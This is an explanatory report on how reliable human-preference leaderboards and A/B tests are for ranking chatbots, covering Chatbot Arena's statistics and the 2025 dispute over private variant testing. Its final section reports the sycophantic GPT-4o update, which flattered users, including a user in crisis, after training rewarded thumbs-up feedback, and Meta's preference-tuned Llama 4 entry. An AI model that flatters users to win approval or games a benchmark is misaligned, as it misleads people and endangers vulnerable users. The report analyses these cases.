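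People broadly agree about facts and disagree about values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various traits from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Whether a model should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely. A vote for a false answer therefore usually conflicts with what the voter wants, while two people who disagree about an answer on abortion may both be voting as they intend.

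Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide. The importance that participants gave a trait in the survey correlated only weakly with how much they said it mattered when they chose an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation topic, the models or the task design could explain this.

When groups do want different things, the ranking depends on who votes, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of younger users prefer chatbot A to chatbot B, but only 45 percent of older users do. If the voters are half young and half old, A wins with 52.5 percent. If a quarter are young, B wins with 51.25 percent.

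For this reason, Kirk and colleagues argue that developers should consider carefully whose feedback they collect. Their dataset includes British and American samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, though drawn from paid online workers who spoke English. Scale AI's voters are much less typical of the public. Their median age is 31, and 89 percent have a degree. Older or less educated customers could rank the models differently, even if Scale's ranking accurately reflects its own users' preferences.

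An apparent difference between groups can also be noise. With 300 independent votes from each group, the difference between their preferences has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 7 points could easily be chance. A study that compares 21 models across many groups will produce some large gaps by chance, so a team should check any striking one with new participants.

The groups may also ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues found that some groups were more likely than others to raise particular topics. A group could then rank a chatbot low because it handles their usual topics badly, even if both groups would judge any given answer the same way. To rule this out, a team can ask both groups to rate the same answers to the same prompts. If the groups still disagree after learning about any factual errors in the answers, the company has to decide whose preferences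 to follow, or offer each group the version it prefers.

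## How few votes decide the top of public leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks one model above another no matter how small the gap between them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 from Chatbot Arena was enough to change which model ranked first.

### Finding the most influential votes

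Nobody could test every possible group of votes. A set of 57,000 votes contains more than 10^194 different groups of 57, according to MIT News' *Study* (2026). Huang and colleagues instead fit the Bradley–Terry model once and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. They then drop the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, using the approximation

gap after dropping ≈ original gap − sum of the dropped votes' contributions

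Finally, they refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has really changed. The procedure takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

A vote contributes most when its result is surprising. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, one vote changes a model's score by roughly

(result − predicted chance of winning) / sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's votes

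where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the predicted chance of winning each vote. Suppose a model has 2,000 votes, p(1 − p) averages 0.2, and the model meets a weak opponent that it should beat 90 percent of the time. A win raises its score by 0.1/400 and a loss lowers it by 0.9/400, so the loss counts nine times as much. On Arena's scale, that loss costs about 0.4 points. Dropping two such losses would lift the model past a rival half a point ahead.

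On Chatbot Arena, two preview versions of GPT-4 also swapped places when the researchers dropped two votes in which one of them had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better. But the method searches for upsets, so finding these two doesn't show that odd votes are common.

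The researchers ran the same test on other leaderboards, on MT-Bench (a set of 80 designed questions), and on basketball and tennis results:

| Dataset | Votes or matches | Removed to change first place | Share removed | Removed to change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | not tested |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
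| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-Bench, judged by a language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| Men's professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | not tested |
| MT-Bench, judged by people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The researchers refit the model each time, so every change of leader in the table is real. The search can miss smaller groups of votes that matter only in combination, so the true minimum may be lower than the number shown. Lower down the Chatbot Arena ranking, three votes changed which models made the top five, and one vote changed which made the top ten.

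Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's top ranking was harder to change because experts, mostly graduate students, judged answers to carefully chosen questions. But when a language model judged the answers, the top ranking was still much harder to change than any arena's, so the expert judges can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench also compared only six models, which made a near-tie at the top less likely.

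A larger lead takes more votes to overturn. To change the leader in the Chatbot Arena data, the researchers had to drop two votes from the full data, 38 after removing the second-placed model, and 63 after removing the models in second to fifth place. Basketball rankings were about as fragile as chatbot rankings, probably because the best teams in NBA history are also closely matched.

### Worst cases and fresh samples

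Removing two of the 57,477 votes changed the leader. The researchers chose the two votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and nobody loses votes this way. The result shows that the top two models were almost exactly level. It does not estimate how often a new set of votes would produce a different leader.

The percentages are also hard to compare across datasets. If one model leads another by z standard errors over n votes, it has z × √n more wins than losses, and dropping that many wins erases the lead. With 10,000 votes, a lead of two standard errors is 200 votes, or 2 percent. With a million votes, it is 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percent. The two leads are equally reliable, but the larger dataset looks ten times as fragile. Tennis passes the researchers' usual test, in which removing 1 percent of the data must not change the leader, but six matches is a slim margin. If two players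 had met 278 times, one would need about 33 more wins than the other for a significant lead.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is a better guide to what new votes would do. Huang and colleagues dropped 1 percent of the votes at random and repeated this 100 times. The Chatbot Arena leader kept first place in 77 percent of the trials, and in 97 percent when they dropped only 0.1 percent. On every other dataset, the leader kept first place in all 100 trials with 1 percent dropped.

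Dropping a random 1 percent of votes typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error (√0.01). Since this changed the leader in 23 percent of trials, the lead was roughly 0.07 standard errors. A fresh set of 57,477 votes would therefore reverse the order of the two GPT-4 previews about 48 percent of the time.

Surviving all 100 trials is weak evidence that a model's lead is secure. A model ahead by a quarter of a standard error would survive them all about half the time, but a new sample of votes would reverse its lead about 43 percent of the time.

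Leaderboards usually express this uncertainty with confidence intervals. Chatbot Arena calculated them with the bootstrap, which draws many new sets of votes at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and refits the scores each time. The middle 95 percent of a model's scores form its interval. Arena ranked a model below another only if the other's interval lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place.

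The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the removal test on this ranking. On Chatbot Arena, the researchers had to drop 29 votes to bring another model into the group tied for first place. They conclude that the ranking is still fragile after the intervals have allowed for random error. That is true, but some model will be close to any cut-off, and a model that barely joins a tie has not overtaken any other model. On Search Arena, they had to drop fewer votes to change the tied group than to change the leader. The two GPT-4 previews were separated by 0.07 standard errors, so their intervals were almost identical and correctly showed that their order was uncertain.

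The removal test is still useful because it identifies specific votes that people can inspect. Unlike ordinary bootstrap intervals, it also doesn't assume that votes are independent. If the same people vote many times, and their tastes make the data half as informative as the same number of independent votes, correct intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide as the published ones.

### Careless votes

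Visitors to Arena gain nothing by voting carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested what would happen if some of them voted at random. They took a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes, treated it as correct, replaced a share of the votes with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
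|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10 percent of the votes random, one of three models fell five places, another rose five and the third did not move, as one would expect from noise. None of the three was near the top, and together they appeared in less than a tenth of the votes, so their scores were already uncertain.

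Random votes pull every win rate towards one half without favouring any model. If 10 percent of votes are random, a true win rate of 55 percent becomes 54.5 percent. The lead shrinks by a tenth, and a leaderboard needs about 23 percent more votes (1/0.9²) to detect it equally well. More votes can therefore make up for random voting, but not for the bias from careless habits that favour some models, such as always picking the longer answer.

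Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless. Filtering out votes that disagree with the majority would not work, because careful people disagree too. They asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, did not exceed 0.28 out of 1 on any aspect of the answers.

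Careless voters may be easier to detect than careless votes, since a person who always votes at random will have an odd overall record. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. This can't do much about a visitor who casts one random vote and leaves.

### Different rankings from the same votes

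Even with a fixed set of votes, the ranking depends on how the leaderboard calculates scores. Elo, Chatbot Arena's original system, updates a model's rating after each vote:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

In Elo, the constant K sets how far a single result can move a rating. Suppose model A wins 51 percent of 1,000 votes against model B. Bradley–Terry puts A 7 points ahead, whatever the order of the votes. Under Elo with K = 32, a common setting for inexperienced chess players, the last few votes can outweigh hundreds of earlier ones. If the two ratings are level before the last three votes and A loses all three, it finishes about 87 points behind.

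Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. Roland Daynauth, a doctoral student, explained to the University of Michigan (2025) that AI models do not change between releases and can play many games at once, so their games have no natural order.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) shuffled simulated and real votes to test how their order affects Elo rankings. Elo ranked a pair of models reliably when one won at least 60 percent of 1,000 simulated votes, but when the split was close to even, the order of the votes could determine which model ranked higher. The same happened with real votes on two versions of the model Dolly, where one had won 51 percent of the comparisons between them. The researchers recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles.

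Averaging ratings over many shuffles of the votes removes the effect of vote order, but it can't make up for having too few votes. It also doesn't always settle the order of closely matched models. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) twice averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 shuffles of the same data and got different ranks for two models.

They also compared Elo and Bradley–Terry with two other methods. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. The Markov chain method imagines people wandering from model to model, usually moving to the winner of a randomly chosen match, and ranks models by how often they receive a visit. The researchers applied all four methods, and a simple ranking by win rate, to 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models and to a controlled study in which 11 models had played almost equally often. This is how closely each ranking matched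 the one from Bradley–Terry, where 1 means an identical order:

| Method | Arena votes | Controlled study |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Glicko | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Markov chain | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Win rate | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The choice of method mattered more on Arena, where some models had fewer than 1,000 matches and others more than 30,000. With counts this uneven, a model's win rate depends heavily on which opponents it met, and the methods adjust for this differently.

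No method was best on every measure. When voters preferred model A to B and B to C, Bradley–Terry ranked the three in that order 77 percent of the time on the Arena data, compared with 68 percent for Elo. But Elo was better at predicting votes the researchers had held back. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of matches and Bradley–Terry for small or balanced ones. They advise against Elo because it is unstable.

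A leaderboard's operator makes many smaller choices too. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter against repeated prompts, which removes about 10 percent of votes. Later that month it gave more weight to votes on models that appear less often, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just chatted with. Arena added corrections for both tendencies.

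Any of these choices affects far more than two votes and could reverse a near-tie, though not necessarily a larger gap. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, it reported only minimal changes in rank. Outsiders can test some of these choices because LMArena has published its ranking code and sets of past votes.

### When to treat two models as tied

Arena no longer shows ties in its rank column. In November 2025 LMArena announced a new method that gives every model its own rank, based on its score alone, alongside a "rank spread" that shows the uncertainty. Arena defines the spread as follows:

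best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval is above this model's

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Suppose three models have intervals of 6 points on either side of their scores:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494–1506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1491 | 1485–1497 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1482 | 1476–1488 | 3 | 2–3 |

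Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are tied by that rule because both could be second, even though A's whole score interval is above C's. Score intervals are therefore better than rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a real difference in voters' preferences. Intervals that do overlap are harder to interpret, because the test is stricter than it looks. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference between them is

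√(margin of A² + margin of B²)

For A and B this is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so their 9-point difference is just significant even though their intervals overlap. The stricter test has some merit when a reader scans a whole leaderboard, because twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and at the usual threshold about nine or ten of them would appear to differ by chance.

Small gaps take many votes to confirm. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, for example, are 7 points apart. If each model had faced equally strong opponents and all the votes were independent, each would need about 19,000 votes for the gap to be statistically significant, and about 38,000 for their confidence intervals to stop overlapping.

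A tie means that the votes are not enough to order the models, which may still differ in quality. What a team should do about a tie depends on the width of the intervals. Suppose two models are 7 points apart and each has a margin of 6 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points in favour of the lower model to 15.5 points in favour of the higher one. Even with a 15.5-point lead, voters would prefer the higher model only about 52 times in 100. The team can therefore choose on price, speed or safety and give up little of what Arena's voters value.

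If each model instead had a margin of error of 40 points, the higher one could be up to 64 points better, in which case voters would prefer it about 59 times in 100. That difference might be worth paying for, so the team has reason to wait for more votes or collect its own. If it has to decide now and the models are otherwise equal, the higher-scoring one is still the better guess.

The intervals cover only random error in the votes. They don't account for biases the voters share, or for a developer's choice of which private variant to publish. They also apply only to the prompts Arena voters write, which may have little in common with a company's own work. A company that wants a model to summarise sales reports would learn more from testing models on a few hundred of its own reports than from another 10,000 Arena votes.

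## Testing many variants and publishing the best

A leaderboard's confidence intervals are calculated as if the developer would have published a model's score whatever it turned out to be. If the developer tests twenty private versions and publishes only the winner, the published score tends to be too high, because the highest score is likely to owe something to luck. This effect is called the winner's curse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that large AI companies had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, and argued that this had distorted the ranking. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the distortion was tiny.

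### The audit

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million contests between models, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. The published records left out private models, so the researchers looked for them with a program that started about 150 contests a day on Arena between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected any model's score.

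The program found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, along with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the one model that came from the 27 tests entered the public ranking in second place. The practice probably began earlier. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI six days later and regained it the next day with a different version, which would be hard to do without testing several versions at once.

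The count of 27 is approximate, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Two Nvidia models, for example, gave their name as Llama Nemotron, after the Meta model that Nvidia had built them on. The researchers identified two of the 27 models from a single answer each. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not include the count in its list of errors. LMArena says that larger companies submit more models because they develop more, and that any developer may do the same if the site has capacity.

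Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could test models privately. LMArena points out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

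Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. Its newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to The Logic. The researchers disclose the connection to Cohere and explain that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of the company's models less often than rival models. LMArena depends on developers' trust in its rankings. Claims based on figures that outsiders can recalculate therefore deserve the most weight.

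### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without disclosing that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers present this 17-point gap as a conservative estimate of how much a developer can gain by making more than one submission.

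LMArena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. LMArena gives a margin of error of 27 points for the higher score and about 20 for the lower one, which it quotes as 1054. The margin of error for the difference is then √(27² + 20²), or about 34 points, twice the observed gap of 17. With scores this uncertain, two identical models would finish at least 17 points apart about a third of the time.

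The gap is therefore ordinary noise, but that doesn't refute the researchers' argument. Identical copies can differ only through noise, and a developer who sees both scores can still publish the higher one. However, the experiment overstates the benefit. A developer who entered a single copy would have been equally likely to get either score, so choosing the higher one gained 8.5 points over the average of the two, not 17. If a developer entered two copies many times, with equally uncertain scores, and always chose the higher one, the average gain would be about 7 points.

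The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both were finalists in Cohere's internal tests, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If these scores were as uncertain as those of the smaller model, noise alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3 percent of the time. Voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, by roughly 55 votes to 45, so a developer who published it would benefit from both a better model and luck in the voting.

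### How many points luck can add

Two entries are few compared with Meta's 27, so Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more variants. They drew the scores of up to 50 variants from a bell curve centred on 1200, took the highest, and averaged the result over 100 runs. The May 2025 version of the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in the main text, but 50 points from 20 in an appendix. The two figures cannot come from the same curve, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

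LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily and that it determined the whole result. The objection is sound, because doubling the assumed spread would double the gain. LMArena ran its own simulation, which started from real Arena votes and made all the variants identical, so their scores could differ only by luck. After 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high.

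A short calculation gives a similar figure. For a model that wins about half of its votes,

standard error of its score ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

which is 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so luck should add about 14 points. Ties could explain why LMArena's figure is lower, since a tie counts as half a win for each side and makes scores less variable. If a third of the votes were ties, the answer would be about 12.

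Singh and colleagues make the same calculation in their appendix and get 17.7 points. They use an approximation for the highest draw, √(2 ln N), that is somewhat too large for 50 variants. On the effect of luck alone, then, the two sides differ by less than 7 points. The formula gives these average gains when all the variants are equally good:

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
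|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note criticising the researchers' simulation, calls such differences negligible. They matter little to someone choosing a chatbot, because voters would prefer a model with a 14-point lead only 52 times in 100. They matter more for the ranking, since only 7 points separated the top two models in late November 2026.

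LMArena also argues that the bias quickly falls to zero as new visitors vote. New votes do dilute the luck, but if the old votes stay in the calculation, they do so slowly:

remaining luck = original luck × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

If a model's score rose 14 points by luck over 3,000 pre-release votes, it would still be 8 to 9 points too high after 2,000 fresh votes, and reducing the error to 1 point would take about 40,000 fresh votes. If Arena instead discarded all pre-release votes, this error would disappear immediately, but the score would be less precise until enough fresh votes came in.

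### A better variant or a luckier one

LMArena mainly argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. If one of 50 variants really is better and the developer releases it, that variant's high score is correct. *Feedback on Figure 7* claims that the researchers mistook this kind of gain for luck.

The simulation behind the 100-point figure includes no voting noise. It draws each variant's true score and picks the highest, so the entire gain reflects real differences in what voters prefer. A gain that large requires big differences between variants. With a standard deviation of 65 points, voters would choose a variant one standard deviation above average over an average one 59 percent of the time. The Decoder wrongly reported that ten entries could gain around 100 points "even when the differences between versions were minimal".

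The appendix by Singh and colleagues answers LMArena by considering noise and real differences together. In its example, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The researchers put the gain at about 56 points and describe it as a selection bias that never vanishes, however many votes come in. With the more exact value for the highest of 50 draws, the gain is 47 points. The shrinkage formula from the theory of noisy scores can then separate the real part from the luck:

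| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Apparent gain from picking the best of 50 | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

In the researchers' own example, about nine-tenths of the gain is real and never vanishes, because voters do prefer the published model. Larger differences between variants increase the total gain but make luck less likely to decide the winner. The appendix therefore shows that private testing can raise a score a great deal, but most of that rise is not an error in the score. The slides that Singh and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 still used the identical copies as evidence but gave no figure for the simulated gain.

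LMArena's argument depends on two conditions. The first is that the public gets the model that won the votes. Singh and colleagues found that nothing guaranteed this. LMArena acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

The second condition is that Arena's voters reward what the reader cares about. A developer who picks the best of 50 variants by votes also selects strongly for length, tone and anything else that sways voters, and new votes won't correct that bias. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena said it is good if testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was less sure, having noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top of the leaderboard. That is one user's impression, but neither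 side's calculations can resolve the disagreement, since both sides define quality by voters' preferences.

Singh and colleagues also raise a question of fairness. They simulated two developers, A and B, where B's models were better on average. A tested several variants and published the best, B entered only one, and A ranked higher. If the scores are accurate, this ranking is correct for the two published models and would mislead only a reader who took it to mean that A generally builds better models. B is still at a disadvantage, because with the same access it could have found and released a better variant. This is a good reason to give all developers equal access, but it is not evidence that the published scores are wrong.

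### Sampling, removals and training on Arena data

The audit found other inequalities that affect how much developers learn from Arena. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34 percent of the contests the researchers sampled, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Appearing in more contests makes a model's score more precise without raising or lowering it, but it also gives the developer more prompts and answers to learn from.

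The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. LMArena accused them of understating the share of open models, saying they reported 8.8 percent when the correct figure was 40.9 percent. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. The paper's figure, 8.9 percent, covers only fully open-source models. Models whose weights anyone can download, but under more restrictive licences, received another 29.7 percent, for a total of 38.6 percent.

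Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models named only 47. The removals affected 80 percent of proprietary models and almost 90 percent of open ones. Removing models can distort the ranking if visitors' questions later change. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would score too low. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and found that removing one halfway through changed the whole order. But they gave the models extreme strengths and weaknesses, with one model beating another 90 percent of the time on the first type of task and only 20 percent of the time on the second, so we can't tell from the simulation how often removals reorder Arena's ranking.

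To find out what the extra data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, against a Meta model of similar size:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
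| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena replied that the result is not evidence about Arena itself, because a language model judged the answers instead of people. The researchers defend the test by noting that rankings on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing models that differ in many ways, and it need not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena-style conversations, which may have learned habits that the automated judge rates more highly than people do.

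Some benefit on Arena is still likely because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. But nobody has measured the gain using human votes, so the 112 percent figure does not represent a gain in Arena score.

### Arena's rules since the audit

In its reply, LMArena proposed to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had 2,000 new votes. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that every developer could test multiple variants. That June, LMArena also began a public list of retired models. It promised that from July it would publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

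Arena introduced the label in September 2025 under the name "preliminary". It applies to the score of any model that was tested anonymously before its release, and Arena removes it after "enough" fresh votes. This covers more models than the original proposal, since it applies even if the developer tested only one variant. It is also vaguer, because Arena does not specify how many votes are enough and the label does not show how many variants the developer tested. That number matters because a score chosen from 50 variants with 1,000 votes each could be 25 points too high, while a score from a single variant needs no correction for luck.

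As of late October 2026, Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private variants, limited only by the system's capacity. The results stay private, and a developer can withdraw a variant before testing ends. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has started, and Arena publishes the score.

Arena has tightened its rules for ensuring that the model it tests is the one released. To get a leaderboard score before the official release, a developer must confirm in writing that the two models are identical and release the model within two weeks. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena has also changed its wording on how often each model appears. The April 2026 version gave new and leading models as examples of those Arena might show more often. The October version drops these examples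 but still allows Arena to adjust how often models appear for accuracy and user experience.

Singh and colleagues had asked for two larger changes: permanent publication of every variant's score, and a strict limit on private variants, for example three per developer at a time. Arena has adopted neither. A limit of three would greatly reduce the gain from luck. With 1,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants would gain about 9 points, compared with 25 for the best of 50. But the limit would also stop developers from using Arena to find real improvements among more candidates. Publishing every score would avoid that problem and let readers estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck.

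Scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release would remove the luck without revealing any private results. Arena can restrict votes by date. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Its published policy does not require this for models that developers chose through private testing.

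## Two 2025 releases that followed human preference scores

In April 2025, OpenAI and Meta each released a chatbot model after good results with human judges, and both then had to explain themselves. OpenAI withdrew its ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a leaderboard score from a different version of the model. Both problems seem to have come from what the scores measured or which model was tested, rather than from an unlucky sample of votes.

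### How OpenAI built and reviewed the update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published its own account of the failed update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the update's release. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times.

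OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each update, engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it for release. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to score answers on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the chatbot behaves.

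For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the chatbot's memory of its users and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose training scores each answer by

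reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

where w is the weight on user feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. Training favours flattery once 0.5 × w exceeds 0.3 × (1 − w), which happens when w passes 0.375. If w starts at 0.30 and either of two changes would raise it to 0.35, a team that tests them separately sees no harm. Together they raise it to 0.40, and the chatbot starts to flatter. OpenAI's real signals are more numerous, and its account gives no weights.

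The combined model then went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What OpenAI looks at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by experts | How the model behaves in long hands-on use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
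| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. None of the four reviews included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI did have tests for invented facts and deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to stop a launch.

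### The decision to launch

OpenAI A/B tested the handful of finalists with some of its users. The clear winner was a version that employees came to call HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, according to four employees.

But the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found that HH prolonged conversations too much and praised users too lavishly. OpenAI chose to follow the good numbers over the subjective doubts of some expert testers. It later explained that users who tried the model had responded well, and called the decision "the wrong call".

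The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had more than vague unease to weigh against the A/B test.

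The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints followed at once. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other examples were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. The chatbot congratulated them for speaking the truth. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

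That version, which employees called GG, dated from late March and had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as seems likely, it measured only the effect of the latest update and not the drift over several updates.

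Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be used to measure the harm from HH, because it was in general use for only about four days and several of the conversations took place over weeks or months with other versions of the chatbot.

### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

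Nothing OpenAI or its employees have made public suggests that HH won by luck. Outsiders can't check this directly, because OpenAI's account omits the number of people in the test, the size of HH's lead and its margin of error.

Luck is still an unlikely explanation, based on a rough calculation. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If OpenAI had tested HH on 0.1 percent of them, the share with which Google usually starts its live experiments, about 500,000 people would have taken part. Suppose half of them got HH, half got the old version, and about half of each group came back on a given day. The difference between the groups would then have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so a one-point rise would be seven standard errors. With a tenth as many people, it would still be more than two. Choosing HH as the best of several candidates would also exaggerate its lead,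 but only slightly with so little noise.

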